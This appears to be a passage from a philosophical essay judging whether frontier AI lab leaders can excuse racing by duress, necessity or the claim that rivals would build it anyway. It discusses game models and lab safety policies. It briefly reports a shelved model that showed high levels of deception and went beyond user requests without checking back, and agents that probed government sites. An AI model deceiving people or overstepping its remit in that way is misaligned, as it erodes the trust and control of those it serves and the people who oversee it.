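If lab leaders were held to a standard because they present themselves as responsible, developers who promise nothing would be judged more leniently, and careful people might decide not to lead labs. The standard should instead come with the power to direct the training of a frontier model, and so apply even to leaders who have never spoken about safety. It should require steadiness under pressure rather than foresight, since a leader who honestly and competently judges a model to be safe has not given in to pressure, even if she turns out to be wrong.

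### What holding back would cost

A lab leader who slows down could lose money, her position and her influence over how the technology develops.

Financial pressure is the easiest to judge, because people with much less money than lab leaders have given some up. Jacob Coxon was 27 and working on the early stages of training models when he left Anthropic. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was also leaving the industry. He kept his shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before, so his sacrifice was limited. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he worried about what the pressure would lead to, and thought that "excessive paranoia" about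 OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead.

Coxon felt the financial pull that everyone at a frontier lab feels and resisted it, though he is not a witness to Anthropic cutting corners. Chief executives have far more money at stake in absolute terms, but most of them could lose more than half of it and still be rich.

Losing one's position may hurt more. A founder may have given a decade to the company, and the board could replace her with someone less cautious. She may also feel she owes it to her staff to keep going. Sliwa describes a friend who supplies a false alibi out of loyalty, which is an understandable motive but not an excuse. Loyalty to colleagues is an even weaker reason when acting on it puts strangers' lives at risk.

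A leader who holds back does not always lose her job. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception, and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back. A few days earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models for the second time in three months, and it expected to have to "hit pause" again, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and competing hard with Anthropic. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that Sam Altman, its chief executive,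 was still due to give the main speech at its developer conference the day after the announcement.

A defender of the labs can reply that both examples involved far less pressure than withdrawing from the frontier would. Anthropic lost one researcher when Coxon left, and he had no employees or investors to answer to. OpenAI shelved one model while it went on selling another, GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for Astra was so heavy that the company had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September. A lab that withdrew from the frontier would lose far more than a few months' head start, and someone firm enough to delay a model might not be firm enough to withdraw.

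The defender could add that a moral excuse doesn't always require a threat of death. In Sliwa's example, police intimidate a witness into giving false testimony, and an innocent person goes to prison. The threats were less serious than years in prison, so the witness should have refused to lie, but the distress of the interrogation may still excuse him.

The reply is right that these examples prove less than a withdrawal would. But an excuse has to cover what a leader did, and most decisions to race are decisions about pace. A lab that trains its next model now, when it could have waited for better safeguards, can't excuse itself by saying how terrible closing down would be. OpenAI's pauses suggest that a lab under as much pressure as any other can bear to wait, at least for a while. If its rivals never waited, repeated pauses might eventually amount to withdrawal, and then OpenAI's pauses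 would no longer be a useful comparison. Even then, the leader would only be losing a business. Sliwa's witness was alone with the police and had never taken a job that required him to stand up to them, whereas a lab leader has lawyers, colleagues and time, and took a job that includes resisting commercial pressure. The ferry captain has to risk her career to protect a few hundred passengers, and it would be odd to ask less of a lab leader who may be endangering everyone.

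Of these losses, only the loss of influence has any moral weight for the people a leader endangers. It could matter to other people if more careless developers would take her place. To the extent that she just enjoys being at the centre of things, losing her influence is a private loss and counts for no more than losing her job.

A lab leader who argues that holding back would leave the world in more danger is making a claim of lesser evil, rather than asking others to make allowances for her. If that claim is true, even the bravest person would have just as much reason to race. If Baron is right that a justification requires only a reasonable belief, the leader might not have to be correct about what would happen without her. But she would need good grounds for her belief, and the strength of the pressure on her doesn't provide any.

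## Racing as the lesser evil

A lab leader who claims that racing is the lesser evil is pleading necessity, which avoids several problems that defeat a plea of duress. According to Morawetz's *Justification*, under most modern statutes the danger can come from people as well as nature and can threaten property as well as life, and the person pleading necessity needs no personal stake in the harm she prevents.

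### The necessity test

Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code contains the best-known version of the defence. It justifies conduct that a person believes is necessary to avoid an evil to herself or someone else, on three conditions. The evil she avoids must be greater than the one the law she broke is meant to prevent, no other provision can deal with her specific situation, and the legislature must not plainly have meant to exclude the defence. As Understanding Criminal Law's *Model Penal Code* (2022) points out, a judge or jury decides which evil was greater, not the person who acted. For example, a captain who saves valuable paintings and lets his passengers drown can't defend himself by saying he cared more about the paintings.

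Few legislatures have accepted this test unchanged. Hoffheimer (2007), in *Codifying Necessity*, found that the federal government and most American states had refused to enact any general necessity defence, and that the states with one had restricted it heavily. In the Hawaii Revised Statutes, for instance, *Choice of evils* follows the Code closely but also requires the harm to be imminent. Section 3.02 is therefore a better guide to the moral idea than to how a court would rule.

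Applied to AI, the argument has five premises:

1. A rival's victory would be a great evil.
2. Racing makes that victory less likely.
3. Racing adds less danger than it removes.
4. Nothing milder would do.
5. Racing wrongs nobody who has a veto over it.

If all five are true, racing is permissible. The second is false if the lab makes no difference to who wins, and the fourth is false if the rivals could agree to slow down together. The fifth does not appear in the Code, but few people would accept the argument without it. Morawetz imagines a healthy person whose organs would save eight dying patients. Killing him would save more lives than it would end, but nobody could defend it as necessary, because he is entitled to refuse however many people need his organs.

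### A worked example

The third premise rests partly on arithmetic. Suppose a careless company is building a very powerful AI with no competition, and its system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a careful lab entered the race, it would have a 50% chance of winning, and its system would have only a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The average risk would then be 15%, so entering looks like a good idea.

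This leaves out the effect of hurry. Once there are two developers, each has a rival to beat and so a reason to test less. If hurry raises both risks by a tenth, the average becomes 16.5%. The careful lab's entry helps only if hurry raises both risks by less than a third, because at a third the average is back to 20%.

That margin shrinks quickly if the careful lab is less careful than it thinks. If its true risk is 15%, the average risk before any hurry is 17.5%, and the lab's entry does harm once hurry raises the risks by more than about 14%. The margin is the same if the lab's risk really is 10% but it wins only a quarter of the time.

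*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives some reason to worry about racing. In its early model of an AI race, several teams differ in skill and choose how much safety to give up for speed. The less safety the winner keeps, the more likely a disaster becomes. Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can raise the danger, especially when cutting corners matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. The model is too simple to use for estimating whether a real lab's entry would raise the risks by 5% or 50%. But it does reveal a problem with citing rivals as a reason to race, since a careful lab that enters because it fears a rival's victory is acting on the same fear that leads teams in the model to cut corners.

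### Disputed inputs

Nobody can measure the numbers in this example for real labs. Suppose informed people's estimates ranged from 5% to 18% for the careful lab's own risk, and from 5% to 50% for the effect of hurry. Then entry might cut the danger from 20% to about 13%, or raise it to nearly 29%. Disagreement this wide is plausible. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers, wrote in TIME in 2023 that nearly half of more than 550 respondents saw at least a 10% chance that human-level or better AI would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. The rest presumably thought it less likely. This is deep uncertainty, in which informed people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would give them.

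One response is to ignore the probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but both options have a catastrophic worst outcome. A lab may lose control of its own system if it races, and a rival may lose control of an equally dangerous one if the lab holds back. Judging extinction to be worse than tyranny doesn't help, because holding back does not rule out extinction.

Lazar, in *In dubious battle*, rejects the idea that someone who kills without knowing all the relevant facts should have to meet a standard like the criminal courts' "beyond a reasonable doubt". If he is right, it would also be unfair to require a lab to be nearly certain that racing is the lesser evil. But the lab still needs more than a sincere guess. Under section 3.02, a person who is reckless or negligent in judging that her conduct was necessary loses the defence against any charge for which recklessness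 or negligence is enough. The charge against the labs, of imposing a risk, is of this kind, so a lab that picked convenient figures could not defend itself by saying it believed them.

### The case for a national race

The argument for racing is strongest when the rival is an authoritarian state. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in a series of essays in June 2024. He argued that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would give whoever had it a decisive military and economic advantage. If AI systems could also speed up AI research, a lead of months might quickly become overwhelming. A dictatorship with that much power could watch and manipulate its subjects so effectively that nobody could ever remove it. A democracy might abuse the same power, but its courts and elections make this less likely.

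Aschenbrenner also argued that racing could make AI safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". The leader can use part of its lead for safety work, so a country two years ahead, unlike one two weeks ahead, can stop for six months to fix a dangerous system. The United States could also use its lead to press other countries to accept common safety rules.

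*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but adds two arguments in its favour. The first is that AI that works as intended could cure diseases and make people much richer, and delay would postpone these benefits. The second is that safety researchers may need advanced systems to study, and later to help with the research, in which case slowing AI down would slow safety work too.

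These points can change the result of the worked example, which counted only catastrophes. Suppose the rival is a dictatorship, and its victory without a catastrophe would be a tenth as bad as a catastrophe. On a scale where a certain catastrophe scores 100, staying out of the race then scores 28. The risk of catastrophe contributes 20, and a tenth of the remaining 80 adds 8. Entering the race now lowers the expected harm as long as hurry raises both risks by less than about 64%, nearly twice the earlier margin. Someone who thinks permanent dictatorship is much worse than a tenth as bad as a catastrophe could accept even more hurry.

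Katzke and Futerman (2024) also oppose racing, but *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which a state would choose to go ahead. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of it, which would put human survival at risk. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence and then either lose control of it or dominate everyone else. A state that cares most about its own survival regards these outcomes as equally bad, so it chooses the 10% risk.

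That reasoning doesn't carry directly over to a plea of lesser evil, which has to count everyone's losses and not only one state's. Suppose that a quarter of the 20% is a risk of losing control, the rest is a risk of Chinese dominance, and dominance is a fifth as bad as extinction. Holding back then has an expected harm of 8 and going ahead has one of 10, so the United States should hold back. Katzke and Futerman mention the physicist Arthur Compton, who took the extreme view that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. One can hold a less extreme view and still think that everyone's death should count as worse than a country's defeat.

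### Whether a lead would buy safety

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of a national race. The United States could lose it. Fear of a shift in the balance of power could start a war, perhaps a nuclear one. Or people could lose control of the AI, so that neither country wins. Aschenbrenner hoped a lead would reduce this last danger, so much depends on whether a country could gain a lead and then use it for safety.

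Katzke and Futerman doubt that the United States could gain a large lead peacefully. If superintelligence would put China at America's mercy, China has reason to attack or sabotage the project before it succeeds. China might hold back if it thought it could still win, but that requires a close race, which leaves neither side time to spare for safety. China might also catch up by stealing the American systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI companies can't yet reliably prevent theft by a determined state. A larger American lead therefore gives China more reason to end it by force or theft.

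A country with a lead must also be willing to use it to slow down. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has sought global AI dominance while showing little concern about alignment. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. Aschenbrenner can reply that these are reasons to elect better leaders, and that China's rulers don't face elections. That is fair, but his argument then supports racing only under a government that would slow down once ahead.

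The argument from safety research is weaker than it looks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it, so they learn less about each. A race also pulls people and computers away from safety work. And alignment doesn't address every danger, since an AI that does exactly what its owners want could still help them seize power or frighten another country into war.

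A democracy that already has a lead may still have good reason to protect it, for instance by guarding its systems against theft. But if a lead is valuable because it allows caution, a country with a substantial lead, such as the one Anthropic describes, should already be using some of it to be cautious.

### What the models say about a rival's choice

People who call the race inevitable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with that model, then lower the payoff when both sides race, because of the added danger, and the payoff for racing alone, because a decisive advantage may be hard to get. Katzke and Futerman prefer what they call a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other will. The table gives one side's payoffs in each version. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

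| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, revised | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| You race alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Your rival races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing always gives you a better outcome than holding back. In the trust dilemma, holding back is better if you think there is more than a one-in-nine chance that your rival will do the same. With the revised figures in the middle column, racing does as well as holding back if your rival holds back and better if your rival races, so any doubt about your rival favours racing.

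Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would answer that your rival's choice depends on yours. If your rival were certain to race once you did, then on their figures you should hold back as long as there is more than a one-in-three chance that your rival would hold back too. They also argue that there was no real race yet when they wrote, and that China did not appear to be pursuing one. If they are right, a country that races because it expects its rivals to race may cause them to do so.

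In all three versions, racing is the better choice against a rival who is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to draw that conclusion, partly because extinction may be much worse than domination by an adversary. If joining in made extinction much more likely, the payoff when both race could fall below zero, and it would be better to let the rival race alone. That depends on how much danger a second racer adds, which is the same question about hurry as in the worked example. The models take this added danger as an input, so they can't be used to estimate it.

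### When everyone makes the same plea

Grace compares AI development to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that, although sprinting might break the ice, Bob might sprint, and he can at least sprint more carefully than Bob. Bob can presumably reason the same way about him.

Suppose two labs each believe that their own system carries a 10% risk and the other's 20%, and that hurrying would raise both risks by a fifth. Assuming an even chance of winning, each calculates that entering the race will cut the danger from 20% to 18%, so both enter. Both may be sincere, and their arithmetic is correct. But if they are in fact equally careful, and either would have carried a 15% risk alone, they have raised the danger from 15% to 18%.

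A plea of this kind can still be true. Both sides in a war usually claim to be defending themselves, and sometimes one of them is right. A lab that really is much safer than its rivals doesn't lose its justification because a reckless lab makes the same argument. But since reckless labs find the argument as persuasive as careful ones do, a lab learns very little about which kind it is from being persuaded. It needs evidence that a reckless lab could not also produce, such as test results that outsiders have checked.

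Even if nobody is mistaken, a prisoner's dilemma justifies at most each racer's response to the other, not the race itself. A lab that relies on it should be eager to stop if its rivals will. Morawetz reports a related criticism of necessity as a defence. We may accept a rule such as self-defence because it reduces harm overall, without wanting people in danger to decide case by case which harm is smaller. If anyone who thinks herself the safest were allowed to race, a great many people would qualify, and most of them would have to be wrong.

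### How large the margin must be

Most philosophers who accept lesser-evil justifications for harming people think a slight improvement is not enough. This is a stricter test than the one in the worked example, where the careful lab's entry seemed worthwhile if it reduced the risk at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-defence explains that people harmed as the lesser evil keep their rights, so the good achieved must exceed the harm by a "substantial disparity". *The Limits of Self-Defense* likewise holds that killing an innocent bystander as a side effect can be justified only if his death is substantially less bad than the harm prevented. Some laws set a similar standard. New York requires that avoiding the injury "clearly outweighs" the reasons for obeying the law, and the German Criminal Code, in the translation in CJAD's *Necessity*, requires that the protected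 interest "substantially outweighs" the one harmed.

*Justifying Harm* (Rodin 2011) describes a man who rushes to save an infant from falling off a precipice, knocking over a bystander and bruising his ribs. The man acts rightly but owes the bystander an apology or compensation, whereas a lab that caused a catastrophe might leave nobody to compensate.

In her Tanner Lectures, Frances Kamm goes further than asking for a margin. She describes a side constraint against harming people who threaten nobody as taking priority over producing a greater good, not merely weighing against it. She also discusses turning a flood or an unmanned missile away from a large city towards a small town, which may be permissible even where killing people in some other way to save the city is not. A racing lab can't easily use this example, because it builds a second dangerous system in the hope of finishing first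 rather than diverting its rival's system onto fewer people.

An absolute constraint would forbid even the small risks of everyday life, so many philosophers accept a limit to it. Alexander, in *Deontology at the Threshold*, sets out the view that one may not kill an innocent person to save two or three others, but may do so to save a large enough number. A defender of racing can't appeal to the billions of lives at stake to show that this threshold has been met, because the lab would be endangering everyone in order to protect everyone.

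Whether entry is justified depends on how much danger the lab adds compared with how much it removes. Suppose hurry raises both risks in the worked example by a fifth, so that entry lowers the total from 20% to 18%. The lab removes ten percentage points, because half the time its rival no longer wins. It adds eight, six from its own system and two by hurrying its rival. That is four points of new danger for every five it removes. Diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one, by comparison, causes one death for every five it prevents. Rodin also holds that harm we do is harder to justify than harm we allow, which counts against the lab because it would be building one of the dangerous systems itself.

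The lab can fairly reply that the trolley kills one person for the sake of others, whereas the people whom racing puts at risk are also the people who benefit. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient if surgery carries a 15% chance of death and doing nothing carries a 20% chance. She doesn't need a five-to-one margin, because she isn't sacrificing one person for another.

This weakens the case for a large margin, but less than it seems. Surgeons operate without asking only when the patient can't answer, whereas the public can be asked. The benefits of a national race are also less evenly spread than the risks. An American victory might spare Americans from Chinese domination, but someone in Lagos may care much less which country wins than whether the winner keeps control of its AI. A surgeon can also draw on records of thousands of operations, while the lab relies on its own estimate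 of how careful it is. A gain of two percentage points would disappear if that estimate were slightly wrong.

Even a lab that met the required margin might not be obliged to race. Helen Frowe argues that people with a lesser-evil justification must nearly always act on it, but Lazar and Graham, in *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options*, defend the view that such acts are often permissible but not required. If they are right, a lab with a good case for racing could also hold back without doing wrong, so it would be misleading to claim it had no choice.

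In some versions of the example, entering the race removes much more danger than it adds. Suppose the rival's system carries a 50% risk and the careful lab's carries 5%. If the careful lab wins half the time and hurrying raises both risks by a tenth, its entry cuts the danger from 50% to about 30%. The lab then removes nearly five points of danger for each one it adds. If it had good evidence for those figures and no milder option, it would have a serious case that entry was the lesser evil. But it would have to show that its rival was ten times as dangerous as itself, which is hard to believe because these companies hire each other's researchers.

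## The argument that someone else would build it anyway

People who work on frontier AI seldom give figures for the danger they add and remove. They more often say that if they didn't build it, someone else would. This can mean that their work makes no difference, because similar systems would appear at about the same time without them. It can also mean that their work makes things better, because they displace someone more careless, or that it isn't wrong, because the harm would happen regardless.

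If a lab changes nothing by building AI, it does no harm, but it also does no good by building carefully. Showing that building isn't wrong takes a separate moral argument. A burglar who knows that another gang planned to rob the same house that night is still guilty of burglary, even though the owner would have lost her silver anyway.

Treating these claims as one makes it hard to tell which of them a lab's defenders are relying on. If critics ask for evidence that the lab is more careful than its rivals, the defenders can answer that the technology is inevitable. If critics then ask what good the lab's safety work does if the technology is inevitable, the defenders can return to the claim that the lab is more careful.

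### George and the keener chemist

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, who has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague isn't keen on them either, but says the research will go on whether or not George joins. If George refuses, the post will probably go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would do the work faster.

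If only results count, George should take the job. Williams thought that was the wrong answer, because each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do because we failed to stop them. George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons. Requiring him to drop that opposition whenever another chemist would do the work more eagerly makes him a mere channel for other people's plans. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, by which he meant the connection between what a person does and what he cares about most.

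Williams's appeal to integrity defends an engineer who refuses to join a lab, but it less clearly condemns the people who run one. Most founders of AI companies want to build AI, so they betray no commitment by doing it. But a lab leader who races has let a rival's plans replace her own judgment about the pace, much as George would by taking the job. Williams did not treat integrity as decisive in every case, however. In his other example, a captain is about to shoot twenty prisoners but will spare nineteen if Jim shoots one, and Williams thought that Jim probably should.

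The comparison with George also makes the labs' argument look stronger than it is. George would fill the laboratory's only vacancy, which would keep the keener chemist out. Someone who founds an AI company creates new posts, and the rival she fears keeps hiring. George would also do good only by working more slowly than the man he displaced, whereas a lab has to work about as fast as its rivals to displace anyone.

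### Gunmen and bandits

Jonathan Glover discussed these arguments in a 1975 paper, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". He imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans and leaves that person hungry. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No bandit now makes a difference that any villager can notice, but the village goes just as hungry. Glover concluded that when many people cause a harm together, each is responsible for a share of it, even if the effect on any one victim is too small to notice.

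AI progress comes largely in small pieces. One more paper, hire or data centre rarely speeds up any advance by much, but together they make up the race. Someone who points out how little her own piece matters is reasoning like the bandits in Jonathan Glover's example, who each take one bean from every villager's plate and conclude that they have done no harm, although together they have taken all the food.

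Glover judged acts largely by their consequences, and he did not think the argument always fails. If an equally able replacement is waiting, refusing doesn't spare the victims, so any reason to refuse has to come from side effects, such as the example it sets. He was impatient with people who refuse mainly to avoid doing the evil themselves, because he thought they cared too much about their own purity.

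Derek Parfit went further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined two gunmen who shoot the same man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that excused them both, nobody would have done wrong by killing him, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference on its own. He defined the responsible group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

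Parfit's reasoning defeats the claim that building is permissible because the harm would happen anyway, at least when several labs are building at once. But it doesn't apply to a lab that makes things better. If the second gunman had fired only to knock the first one's weapon aside, and the victim had lost a foot instead of his life, nobody would group the second gunman with the murderer.

Christopher Kutz argued in a 2000 book on complicity that people who knowingly take part in a joint project are accountable for what it does, however little difference each of them makes. His example was the bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference to the firestorm. This is a reply to an engineer who says that a colleague would have written the same code, but it applies less well to competing labs, which have no shared plan.

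### Coal mines and substitutes

Courts have tested the factual side of the argument most thoroughly in disputes over coal, where Australian critics call it the drug dealer's defence. In *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019), a company wanted to dig an open-cut mine near a small town in New South Wales. It argued that if the court refused permission, steelmakers would buy the same amount of coal from new mines elsewhere, so refusal would not help the climate.

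Brian Preston, the chief judge of the state's Land and Environment Court, rejected this for two reasons. The company had not shown that other mines would take its place, which answers the claim that the mine makes no difference. And an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because a hypothetical development might cause it too, which answers the claim that the mine isn't wrong. Preston also thought the mine's effects on the town and the landscape were reason enough to refuse it, so the climate ruling did not decide the case alone.

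In 2017 a US federal appeals court reached a similar view of the facts in *WildEarth Guardians v Bureau of Land Management*. The agency had leased land in Wyoming holding about two billion tons of coal, on the assumption that power stations would otherwise burn just as much coal from elsewhere. The judges called the assumption irrational, because keeping that much coal off the market would raise the price and people would then burn less.

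Other courts have accepted the argument. In 2016 the Queensland Court of Appeal let stand a finding that stopping the proposed Alpha mine would not reduce global emissions, because the coal would come from somewhere else. In 2024 a Dutch appeal court declined to order Shell to cut its customers' emissions by a set percentage, partly because Shell could comply by no longer reselling other companies' fuel, and other traders would take over that business. The argument seems right about resale, since the same oil is still available when one trader stops selling it, but it is much less convincing when a company drills a new well.

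Economists can estimate roughly how much of a withdrawn supply other producers will replace. The amount depends on how strongly producers and buyers respond to the higher price. If the price rise leads other mines to dig two extra tonnes for every tonne that buyers give up, withdrawing 300 tonnes causes other mines to dig 200 more, and the world burns 100 fewer. Replacement is complete only if buyers don't respond to the price at all, or if other mines can expand without limit at the old price.

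### Whether another lab would fill the gap

Substitution may be even less complete in AI, because a new lab can make other labs faster, whereas a new coal mine tends to discourage other mines by lowering the price of coal. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it showed other labs that training a model to reason at length before answering was worth the expense. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and published much of its method. Someone would presumably have found the technique without OpenAI, but perhaps not that year, and a year's delay matters a great deal if safety researchers need the time.

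New labs also attract money. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). If Anthropic had not existed, some of that money would have gone to other AI companies, but investors could also have bought shares in any other industry.

The evidence about talent is mixed. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. People with offers from rival labs would probably have worked on frontier AI anyway. But a company with a reputation for care may also attract people who would not work on it anywhere else.

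Amodei uses this example to support the claim that Anthropic makes things better. He thinks rivals copy practices that win recruits and customers, so the overall risk is lower than if Anthropic did not exist. He is not arguing that Anthropic should rush to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. He admits that setting an example works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the whole field, but he says it still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. If so, a lab could hang back a little and keep some of its good influence, which makes the last and most dangerous increase in speed harder to justify.

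Nobody has measured whether the influence outweighs the acceleration. But the labs' own behaviour suggests that they think their pace matters. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold while it tightened its safeguards. The company would have had little reason to accept the delay if it had thought the same dangers would arrive just as soon from somewhere else.

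### The dispute over Anthropic

Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, started an argument on an online forum about whether the company should be building frontier models. One participant saw no principle that would allow Anthropic to build something that might kill everyone but forbid others to do so. The participant argued that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you may not try to murder him yourself by a method slightly less likely to succeed.

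A defender of the strategy replied that the comparison with murder fails because a person you don't murder normally lives, whereas if Anthropic doesn't build advanced AI, another lab may, and everyone may die anyway. The defender agreed that a lab would be highly reckless to continue if it were the only possible source of the danger and could end it by stopping.

This reply doesn't fully answer the example, because other people are already trying to kill Bob. Most of us still think you may not join in, and criminal courts take the same view of killing someone who would have died anyway. The defender needs to show that your joining in would make Bob safer, and some other examples in the dispute came closer to that. Suppose a country has two parties whose supporters want to wipe each other out. The defender thought it could be right to found a third party with equally bloodthirsty supporters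 but wiser leaders, if that made a massacre less likely. The critic thought this was no better than founding either of the first two.

The defender also pointed out that few people want countries to give up their nuclear weapons unilaterally, even though keeping them risks a nuclear war. But a country can deter an attack with weapons it never fires, whereas training a dangerous model doesn't deter a rival from training one and may well encourage it.

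Much of the disagreement was about facts. Another participant imagined a lab employee who puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% if Anthropic builds the most advanced AI and 30% if another company does. Someone answered that Anthropic building it lowers the risk by those 15 percentage points only if the other companies then don't, and that by default they would. A participant who had stopped working on AI capabilities about ten years earlier could not say how much difference that had made. Another guessed that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, the technology would arrive five to ten years later. If that guess is roughly right, the three companies are in the position of Parfit's gunmen, since each can say that the others would go on without it.

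The critic fell back on a rule against building doomsday machines, arguing that people are too bad at predicting consequences to make exceptions safely. The defender replied that such rules developed in situations where doing nothing is safe. That is a fair objection to applying the rule mechanically, but it doesn't make anyone better at predicting consequences. A lab that asks for an exception still has to show that it is replacing a danger rather than just adding one.

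### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written versions of the argument into their safety policies. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it also requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold. But in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which accompanied the April 2025 revision, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would have to keep its own safeguards more protective than its rival's.

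The clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI promised in August 2026 to extend the framework, but it was still applying the 2025 version on 1 September, when it rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*.

The condition about overall risk turns the claim of making no difference into a test, which is reasonable for some dangers. If anyone can already use a rival's model to design a pathogen, a second model with the same ability adds less danger. Losing control of a model is different, because each new system is another chance for it to happen. If five labs each ran an independent 5% risk of catastrophe, the fifth would still add about four percentage points to the total. A second lab that honestly passes the test also leaves the world slightly more dangerous, and a third lab can then measure its own small addition against that higher level of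 risk.

Anthropic used to make a stronger safety commitment than it does now. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the company's original promise to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. However, a footnote in the 2024 and 2025 versions of the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small.

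The February 2026 revision went much further and dropped the general pledge so that Anthropic wouldn't have to pause alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word.

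Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, makes the company's commitments depend on what its competitors do. The first two commitments below apply to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
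| All competitors at the frontier have strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close and a competitor is careless | No specific commitment to delay |

The last row is an inference from what the other rows leave out. It describes the situation in which people usually argue that a rival would build it anyway, and that situation may soon stop being hypothetical. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on the models it expected to build rather than those it already had.

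Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its commitments don't cover. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic also attaches conditions to any decision that rests mainly on how little risk it adds. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must both approve the supporting risk report. It must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', and report what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. This is much more than most people offer when they say that someone else would do it anyway.

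The argument's weak point is the baseline it uses to judge risk. Anthropic defines this kind of reasoning as judging its own risks in light of those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can avoid the other's risks alone, but they could avoid both sets of risks if they stopped together.

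## How close a threat must be

Many versions of duress, necessity and self-defence require the threatened harm to be imminent, meaning close enough to leave no time for another response. A danger is easier to call unavoidable when it is about to strike, as it is for the getaway driver with a gun to her head or the hiker freezing outside the cabin. But the system a racing lab fears may be years away, and its rival may never build it. Whether the appeal to rivals could meet the imminence requirement depends on what the requirement is for.

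### Closeness as evidence

Paul Robinson, an American criminal law scholar, imagines a ship whose crew discover a slow leak soon after leaving port. The captain unreasonably refuses to turn back. The leak won't endanger anyone for two days, but by then the ship will be too far out to reach land, so the crew can save themselves only by mutinying now. It seems absurd to make them wait until the ship is sinking.

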